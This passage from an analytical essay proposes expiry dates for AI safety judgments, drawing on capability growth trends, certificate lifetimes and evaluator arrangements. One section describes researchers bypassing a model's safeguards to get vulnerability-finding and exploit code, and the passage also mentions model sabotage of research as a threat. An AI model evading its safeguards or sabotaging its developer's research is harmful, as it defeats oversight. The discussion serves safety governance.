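A shorter term reveals failures sooner but doesn't make them rarer. A developer that renews a judgment every 37 days, with a 5% chance of failure in each term, has a 39% chance of at least one failure in a year and finds it after 19 days on average. With the triggers and the 187-day term, the chance of a failure that the triggers miss is under 10% a year, but such a failure goes unnoticed for about three months on average. The 187-day term with triggers is better if even one brief failure would be a disaster, and worse if the harm builds up day by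 day.

The obvious way to estimate h is from past experience. If a developer has seen no failures over a combined n years of judgments, the 95% upper bound on h is about 3/n, by the same reasoning as for a model that fails every attempt at a task. Twelve rule-outs that each held for six months add up to six years, so the upper bound is about 0.5 per year. A developer with that record therefore can't justify letting a judgment last longer than the 37 days.

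### Time horizons

The best-known growth rate for d comes from METR. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of its tasks, which are mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success on a task from how long the task takes a human. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

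Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts the growth from 2019 through 2025 at a little less than two doublings a year. METR's original method gave a doubling every 165 days since 2023, and its revised method of January 2026, with more tasks, gave 131 days. Cotra, who works at METR, also compares two models released two and a half months apart, Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and Opus 4.6 at about 12. That pair alone implies a doubling every two months. With a fourfold margin and two months to respond, these rates give very different terms:

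| Growth rate | Doubling time | Term |
|---|---|---|
| Trend from 2019 through 2025 | A little over 6 months | A little over 10 months |
| Since 2023, original method | 165 days | 8.8 months |
| Since 2023, revised method | 131 days | 6.6 months |
| From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | 2 months | 2 months |

The last row is by far the least reliable. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours, so even if the figure for Opus 4.5 were exact, the doubling time could be anywhere from three weeks to two and a half years. But the older trends seem too slow. In mid-January Cotra used them, with some allowance for faster recent growth, to forecast a horizon of about 24 hours for the end of 2026. Seven weeks later that forecast already seemed much too conservative.

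The formula also works only if each doubling of the time a task takes humans adds the same difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that the added difficulty varies. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was much easier for the models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside the range from 2 to 30 minutes, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, so the formula suits today's models better than it would have suited those of a few years ago.

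A time horizon is a general measure, so it may not reflect a model's ability to do the particular dangerous task that a safety judgment covers. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. This suggests that a developer can, with some caution, use METR's doubling time for a danger that METR doesn't test, but not METR's margin. Averages also hide differences between tasks of similar length. On tasks about as long as GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If a dangerous task is in the first group, the model can do it reliably.

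A term calculated from benchmarks may also be far too short if the danger resembles messy research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times longer than those for real work. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months if each doubling takes four months. METR's tidy tasks are more like real hacking, where an attacker can often tell automatically whether an attempt worked.

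Repeating a test of the danger itself gives a better estimate of d. In the *AgentDoxx* study of interview transcripts, the odds of identifying the speaker doubled about every three months between a model from April 2025 and one from July 2026. The comparison uses two models and a favourable set of transcripts, but it is still more relevant to a hospital with free-text notes than a trend in software engineering is.

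### Capability indices

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score, so it covers a wider range of abilities than METR's tasks. Epoch AI found that the best score grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, with the speedup starting in April 2024. But one of the four measures of progress that Epoch AI examined, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. In that test, models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't aimed their recent training at such conditions. A dangerous capability that developers don't train for may also grow more slowly than the index.

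The index is measured in points rather than doublings, so the margin in points divided by the growth in points per month replaces d × log₂(m). Choosing the score at which a judgment fails is harder, because a general index doesn't identify the score at which a model can help a novice with a virus.

An industry-wide rate can also be wrong for a single developer. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models, and that Anthropic's models didn't have a similar, roughly twofold acceleration until late 2025. A developer should use its own growth rate for judgments about its own models, but a hospital has to use the rate for the best model that anyone can get.

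METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers this recent period using evidence from inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises it as finding that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. If that speed-up also applies to the 131-day doubling time, the 6.6-month term in the table shrinks to 2.3 months, with a range of 0.9 to 4.6 months across the interval. Outsiders can't check the estimate properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

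### Pretraining loss

Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and then train it further on tasks. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's figures for 13 models and argued that developers should use loss as a shared measure for safety standards.

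*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) estimates from a fitted trend that loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's code fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If a developer divided a four-month doubling time by seven, a fourfold margin would last about five weeks, less than the two months needed to respond.

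That would almost certainly be a mistake. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's own shows a break at that time. METR's researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use long written reasoning, which can raise benchmark scores while loss hardly moves. For example, Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that loss changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, even though models became far more useful.

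The acceleration may also be temporary. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, interprets it as a one-off catch-up in which OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems and applied two years of saved-up research within about six months. If so, a developer that extrapolated from the steep part of the line would set its judgments to expire much too soon.

Loss seems more useful for triggering a re-test than for setting an expiry date. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, so an unusually large fall would give the developer a warning before later training begins. But a developer couldn't assume a judgment still holds because loss has stayed flat, since loss doesn't reflect anything a model gains from reinforcement learning. Lorica notes that a fixed limit on loss would also give companies a reason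 to get more out of reinforcement learning instead.

### The lead of unreleased models

All these public trends lag behind the models that developers keep to themselves. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026), a reader of METR's assessment, compared internal and public Anthropic models that shared a date and found a gap of about three weeks of progress. This probably underestimates the full lead, because the compared models seem to be versions of the same underlying model. OpenAI's Astra was already causing alarm inside the company 27 days before its release. Mowshowitz also points to a gap in loss between OpenAI's best public model and its next internal one.

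The developer's lead over public models lengthens the term for some dangers and shortens it for others. If a hospital can have its notes tested with an unreleased model, and the attackers it fears have only public ones, it can add the lead to the term. If the danger is that a model might sabotage its own developer's research, the relevant model is the developer's most advanced internal one, so a finding about the public model is already out of date by the length of the lead when it appears. With a one-month lead, the six-month term in the first example becomes seven months for the hospital and five for the developer.

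### Jumps, shared failures and unknown margins

Users see ability increase in steps, with each release, rather than smoothly. Opus 4.6, for example, had about 2.4 times the time horizon of Opus 4.5. A fourfold margin covers one increase of that size but not two, however much time separates them, so each major release should prompt a check of how much margin is left.

Correlated failures are another problem. Suppose ten hospitals each tolerate a 5% chance that their finding fails before its next review. If the failures are independent, all ten will practically never fail in the same period. If all ten hospitals scrubbed their notes with the same software, there could be a 5% chance that they all fail at once. The average number of failures is the same, but a regulator should worry far more about the second case. Correlation also makes the records less informative, since the developer may learn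 little more about h from twelve rule-outs that depend on one test than from a single rule-out.

Hospitals that use the same software can find a shared flaw sooner if they stagger their reviews instead of holding them all on the same date. If ten hospitals have 187-day terms and space their reviews evenly, one review takes place every 19 days. They would then catch a flaw in the shared software within 19 days instead of up to 187, provided that the first hospital to find it alerts the others and they reopen their own findings.

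An uncertain margin is the largest source of error in the calculation. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) re-analysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For a four-month doubling time and a margin of 4, a 10% error in d changes the term by less than a month. If the true margin is 4/2.3, or about 1.7, the term falls from six months to little more than one, and if it is 9.2, the term rises to almost 11 months. For setting a term, the margin therefore deserves more effort than the growth rate, although most of the public argument is about growth rates. The elicitation gap also reduces the margin, so if a user gets twice as much out of a model as the testers did, the term is shorter by one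 doubling time, which is four months here.

In November 2025, for example, METR measured GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes. METR's danger level of more than 20 hours was at least 7.4 times higher, a margin that would last until early December 2026 at 131 days per doubling. But by February the interval for Opus 4.6, a rival's model, already reached 66 hours. In May, almost seven months before the calculated date, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, so nobody can say exactly when a public model passed 20 hours. In METR's November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) similarly report that the abilities that matter for AI research are growing fast and have become harder to measure. A developer should therefore treat the loss of a working measure as a trigger in its own right.

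### Amodei's 60 to 90 days

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation that includes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a much stronger model to help build the next one. In the formula, this period belongs with r, the time for testing and responding, and is not a term. It guarantees that a developer has that long to test and respond before the model starts speeding up research.

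That is enough time for several rounds of existing tests, given that OpenAI needed 25 days to go from suspecting that Astra was Critical to showing it. It isn't enough time to build a new test from scratch if that takes six months.

Capabilities elsewhere also keep growing during the wait. If they double every four months, they grow by about 40% in 60 days and 70% in 90. With a yearly hazard of 0.5, a finding from the first day has an 8% to 12% chance of failing before the wait is over, so the developer should repeat its most important tests near the end. If every leading developer had to wait, growth would slow and terms across the industry could lengthen, though how much depends on how far AI is driving the progress. The model still needs a term after the wait, because 90 days without problems are weak evidence of what users will get out of it a year later.

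### The term or the first trigger

A developer should use the shorter of the two formulas' results and make cautious estimates, particularly of the margin. Suppose it finishes testing on 1 January 2027. With a fourfold margin, a doubling every three months and two months to respond, the judgment should lapse on 1 May. The hazard calculation with triggers and a rising hazard gives 141 days, or 22 May, so the developer sets the expiry date at 1 May.

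If a trigger fires on 10 March, the judgment should lapse that day. Opening a review while the old judgment stands would invalidate part of the calculation, because the longer hazard terms assumed that triggers stop failures at once. During a two-month review, every failure that a trigger catches can still do harm for two months. Because a trigger ends the judgment immediately, the developer needs to set the limits high enough that ordinary noise in test scores doesn't set one off, or it will soon want to ignore the rule.

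The developer also can't renew the judgment on 1 May by repeating the same argument. If growth went as predicted, the remaining margin will last exactly the two months needed to respond, so the formula gives a new term of zero. To get a longer term, the developer has to show that growth was slower than it assumed, that a better test reveals a larger margin, or that it has added protection. Otherwise, the judgment lapses when its term ends or a trigger occurs, whichever comes first.

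## What happens when a judgment lapses

A lapsed judgment may still be true, but nobody knows until someone tests again. Whoever issues the judgment should decide in advance what the people who rely on it may do in the meantime, because after a lapse everyone who would lose money under strict rules has a reason to argue for lenient ones.

| Consequence | Example | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
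| Warning | An ageing PSA Certified chip | Everything |
| Stop on new uses | An encryption product on NIST's Historical list | Existing uses |
| Added safeguards | A stricter filter on requests to an AI model | Most uses, with more refusals |
| Withdrawal | An airliner that has reached its flight limit | Nothing, if everyone obeys |
| Automatic loss of function | An expired website certificate | Nothing, unless users override the block |

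The right response to a lapsed judgment depends on how much damage could follow if the judgment is false. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a lapsed judgment about a hosted model is false, and that if it is, criminals will use the model to do $50 million of damage a month. The expected damage is $5 million a month. Withdrawing the model would prevent all of it but cost honest users $8 million a month. A filter that stops 80% of the damage would save $4 million and cost users $1 million, so the filter is better. If the possible damage were $500 million a month, withdrawal would be better, because the expected damage that got past the filter would be $10 million, more than the extra $7 million that withdrawal would cost honest users.

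### Grace periods

A grace period lets existing users keep using a model for a while after the judgment lapses. It protects users such as a clinic that checks prescriptions with the model and needs a few weeks to switch to another. Ending the clinic's access overnight could do more harm than the risk that caused the lapse.

Whether a grace period is safe depends on why the judgment lapsed. The margin formula sets aside r months for testing and responding, which a grace period can use. In the earlier example, existing users could continue for two months after the judgment lapses on 1 May. The hazard formula includes no such reserve. If a trigger ended the judgment, the margin may already be gone, and existing users should stop at once unless stopping is itself dangerous.

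Users who expect a grace period to be extended have less reason to prepare for its end, and the EU's repeated extensions for medical devices gave manufacturers good reason to expect one. A developer can limit this problem by fixing the length of the grace period in advance, banning new uses during it and refusing to extend it without new evidence.

### Website certificates

Websites have the best-developed system of automatic expiry. When a browser connects to a site, the site presents a certificate in which an organization called a certificate authority confirms that the holder of a particular key controls the domain. That claim can become false if a thief steals the key or the domain changes hands. Once the certificate expires, the browser blocks the page and shows a warning without anyone having to make a decision.

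An authority can also revoke a certificate early, but then the browser has to find out. In the traditional method, the browser checks with the authority's server whether the certificate has been revoked. If the server doesn't respond, browsers have usually loaded the page anyway, since otherwise one broken server could make thousands of sites unreachable. An attacker who controls the victim's connection can therefore get around revocation by blocking the check. Expiry doesn't have this weakness, because the browser can compare the date in the certificate with the device's clock.

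In April 2025 the industry body that sets the rules, the CA/Browser Forum (2025), voted to shorten certificates' maximum life from 398 days to 47. Apple had proposed the change, according to Davidson (2025), in *TLS Certificate Lifetimes Will Officially Reduce to 47 Days*, and Google had earlier promoted a limit of 90 days. Of the 30 certificate issuers that took part, 25 voted in favour (Zacharopoulos, *Initial Vote Results on Ballot SC-081v3*, 2025). Helme, a security researcher, gives the schedule:

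| Date of issue | Maximum life |
|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days |

If someone steals a site's key at a random moment and revocation fails, they can impersonate the site for half the certificate's life on average, which is 199 days under the old 398-day limit and about 24 under the new one. Revocation would have to work for 88% of 398-day certificates to protect visitors as well as the new limit does.

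The forum is also limiting the age of the evidence. Under the old rules, an authority could issue a 398-day certificate based on a 398-day-old check of who controlled the domain, so the evidence could be 796 days old when the certificate expired. From 2029, certificates can last only 47 days and authorities can reuse a check for only 10, which reduces the maximum to 57 days. AI developers need a similar rule. Without one, a developer could reset the expiry date by signing a new judgment based on an old test.

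The certificate authority DigiCert mentions in *Shortened TLS/SSL Certificate Validity* that short terms also make it easier to replace a weak algorithm. If authorities stop issuing certificates that use a broken algorithm, the last 47-day certificate that depends on it will expire within seven weeks.

The drawback of 47-day certificates is that sites must renew them about eight times a year, which is practical only if software does it. Encryption Consulting's *Stronger Security with TLS Certificates in 47-day Validity by 2029* reports that 72% of organisations had at least one certificate-related outage in the past year and only 34% have a complete view of their certificates. The firm sells help with this problem, so it has an interest in alarming figures, but organisations can't renew certificates they don't know they have.

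AI developers can't copy the 47-day term so easily, because software can confirm in seconds that someone controls a domain but not that a model is unable to help a novice make a virus. METR's autumn assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). A 47-day judgment would lapse before assessors could finish a renewal that took that long. But a developer could automate part of the work by rerunning its automatically scored tests every week and having software switch off a tool if a score crosses the limit.

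### The withdrawal of two models in June 2026

A company that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off for everyone. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, to selected partners who defend computer systems. Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

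On 12 June the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any export or transfer of the models, including giving access to foreign nationals anywhere, even Anthropic's own employees (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 pm and announced that day that it was disabling both models for everyone, because it could not reliably check customers' nationality in real time (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026).

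*Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that two weeks later the government let over 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Anthropic disputed that the bypass justified a withdrawal. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If so, the withdrawal did not keep that code from attackers. But Anthropic was defending its own product, and outsiders couldn't compare its account with the government's. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted that the government had not published the order. The official in charge of export controls later told Congress that other agencies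 had not reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

A short suspension is defensible when nobody yet knows how serious a bypass is, since a minor bypass may lead to a worse one. But nobody had published a rule for which bypasses justify a suspension or what would end it. Anthropic argued that withdrawing models over narrow bypasses would halt nearly all new releases, because no company can prevent every bypass. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent legal process.

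The dispute ended with Anthropic training a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless requests from programmers. The government chose a milder measure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6, asking the company to release it only to vetted partners at first (DW).

To make such decisions more predictable, Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a scale for how serious a bypass is. The scale covers how much ability the bypass adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort an attacker needs and how easily others can find it. Developers and governments could agree in advance on a consequence for each level. A bypass that adds nothing to existing tools might call for a better filter within days, while one that enables many serious attacks on the first try would justify immediate withdrawal.

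Withdrawing a model can't undo what users have already done with it. If anyone used Fable 5 to find a software flaw between 9 and 12 June, they still knew about the flaw on 13 June.

### Releases that nobody can recall

Nobody can take back open weights that people have downloaded, a public dataset, or ciphertext that an eavesdropper has recorded. Under the HHS guidance, for example, a lapse affects only the hospital's future releases. Anyone who keeps a copy can wait until better tools make it useful. An irreversible release is therefore safe only if the judgment behind it stays true for as long as someone could use the material to do harm, and an expiry date doesn't shorten that period.

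Cryptographers already reason like this when they use Mosca's inequality, which includes the number of years that data must stay secret. The margin formula gives a similar result for other releases. If the harmful life is L months and capability doubles every d months, the margin has to be at least

m = 2^(L/d).

With a doubling every four months, a fourfold margin was enough for a six-month term, but open weights that stay useful to attackers for two years need a 64-fold margin. Patient notes that stay sensitive for 30 years need a margin of more than 32,000-fold, even if each doubling takes two years. The risk of sudden failure also accumulates. At a constant hazard of 5% a year, a judgment has about a 5% chance of failing in one year and a 78% chance over 30.

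How long released material can cause harm varies a lot. Attackers will usually abandon an old open model for a better one, unless the better ones have strong safeguards that the old one lacks. A psychiatric diagnosis in released hospital notes can embarrass a patient for the rest of their life. A hospital can still use an expiry date to stop sending new batches of notes and to plan when to warn patients, but the notes it has already released will remain exposed.

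Defences also improve. A model that finds software flaws becomes less dangerous once defenders have used similar models to find and fix the same flaws. If defence improves as fast as attack, the margin doesn't shrink. Better defences can offset the risk from some open models with hacking skills, though many organisations are slow to install fixes. They help less against biological weapons, because vaccines take much longer to produce and distribute than software updates. They barely help with data that has already been exposed, since nobody can change the illnesses a patient had in 2016 or re-encrypt a message that an eavesdropper has already copied.

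Refusing to release something can also do harm. Researchers might use a hospital's notes to find a drug's side effects. With open weights, a hospital can run a model on its own computers without sending patient notes to an AI company, and outside researchers can study the model in ways its developer might not allow. If every release had to be certain to stay safe for 30 years, hospitals could probably never share doctors' notes. A fairer rule is to compare the total expected harm over the material's life with the total expected benefit.

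It can be better to wait before releasing a model's weights, because a developer can't take them back. Suppose releasing them would bring benefits worth B a year, and there is a 10% chance that a year of hosted use would reveal a danger that would do 20B of harm if the weights were public. Waiting a year gives up at most B and avoids 2B of expected harm. If the chance is only 2%, waiting avoids just 0.4B, and it may be better to release the weights now.

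Similarly, the hospital can keep the notes on its own computers and let approved researchers analyse them there, so it can end access when the judgment lapses. This is less convenient, and researchers may still carry away what they read, but they don't leave with the whole file. Sending a message over the internet can't be reversed, so the sender can only switch to stronger encryption early.

### Who decides on renewal

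The developer knows the most about its model and has the most to lose if a judgment lapses. When Anthropic concluded in February that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't replace an entry-level researcher, it relied heavily on a survey of its own staff. METR reviewed that part of the company's risk report, with access to five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions (METR, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, 2026). Outside review of this kind makes it harder for a company to hide a weak argument, but the reviewer sees only what the company chooses to provide.

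A company can instead pay an assessor to work inside it. In September 2026 Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with access comparable to an employee's. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. Anthropic's announcement, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), acknowledges that no standards exist yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

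Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. A month later, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic wrote that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is big enough to survive without Anthropic's money, but its evaluation team may not be. Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding, which doesn't exist yet.

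METR has a more independent arrangement. Anthropic has given six METR employees equipment, office space and access to internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). METR took no payment for its autumn assessment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but Anthropic can remove confidential information, as it did with most of the key evidence in the autumn assessment. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's conclusions depended on the redacted material, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing.

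OpenAI has allowed outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, outside teams assessed abilities such as hacking and planning laboratory work, and their results supplemented OpenAI's own evaluations. Agreements for such tests should limit how long the company can delay publication. When a judgment lasts only a few months, a delay matters almost as much as a redaction, because the report may come out after the judgment has expired.

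Embedded evaluators are well placed to notice triggers, since they can watch a model improve during training. They can publish their doubts, but the company still decides whether to keep using the model. A regulator can force a withdrawal, as the Commerce Department did in June, but it usually knows less about the model. To combine their strengths, the developer could make the case for renewal and an evaluator with inside access could confirm the evidence. If the evaluator refused, the judgment would lapse by law, and the developer could appeal to the regulator.

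The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September, is much looser. The companies are SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the dates they accepted in December:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
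| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for the controls, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a White House statement that the controls should "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". The commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline to finish their work. A company could therefore meet every deadline while its safety judgments got older.

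### Too few evaluators

Auditors may also struggle to do the work. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some outside testers got days with a new model instead of weeks. Several testers often had to share one connection with a usage limit, so they couldn't run large tests in the time they had. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributed these problems to developers giving access voluntarily, so testers "have to stay on their good side".

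Good tests are also expensive. The evaluation company EquiStamp told Axios that a client wanted a harder hacking test that required models to exploit serious, unpublished flaws. Each flaw could cost $50,000 to $100,000 on the market where hackers and governments buy them. Buying 20, the number in the test OpenAI built for Astra from disclosed flaws, would cost $1 million to $2 million.

The shortage of people may be easier to solve. METR's autumn assessment took about 27 weeks of one person's time. If the six Accord companies each needed two such assessments a year, about seven full-time people could do them all, and about 36 could cover five different dangers. Few people have the necessary skills, and companies tend to release models at inconvenient times, but staffing at this scale isn't impossible. From mid-February to mid-March, METR tried assessing several companies together. It had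 access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and studied the risks from AI agents inside those companies (METR, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, 2026). Assessing companies together on a regular schedule would spread the work more evenly than rushing before every release.

### Objections to expiry dates

Critics of expiry dates can argue that renewal will become routine. An assessor who has approved the same argument five times has little reason to read it carefully the sixth time, especially if the developer pays the assessor. Routine renewal is fine for website certificates because the check is exact, but checking an AI model requires judgment. A regulator could test assessors by occasionally giving them anonymized records of a model known to have crossed a threshold. If they approve four out of ten such models, their other approvals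 deserve little trust. Publishing each assessor's refusal rate would also help, though a low rate could reflect careful developers as well as lax assessment.

Another objection is that expiry favours large firms. A $2 million assessment is 0.02% of yearly revenue for a company that earns $10 billion and 20% for one that earns $10 million. Small websites can cope with short-lived certificates because a nonprofit, Let's Encrypt, issues them free and software renews them. Small AI developers have nothing comparable. Exempting companies with low revenue would save them money, but a small company can also release the weights of a dangerous model. It would be better to base the duty to assess a model on what it can do, and to pay for small developers' assessments from a fund to which the largest companies contribute. A small company whose model is far below every threshold would then need only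 a cheap screening test.

An expiry date can create false confidence before it arrives. A buyer who reads "valid until 1 May" may assume that nothing can go wrong in April. But if a judgment has a 5% chance of failing over a four-month term and the hazard is constant, about half of that risk falls in the first two months. Many people similarly took the padlock in web browsers to mean that a site was honest, although a fraudster can get a valid certificate for a domain they own. An open-ended judgment has the same problem for longer, so it makes more sense to present the date better than to remove it. Next to the date, the developer could print the day of the last test, the estimated chance of failure before the date and the events that would end the judgment early.
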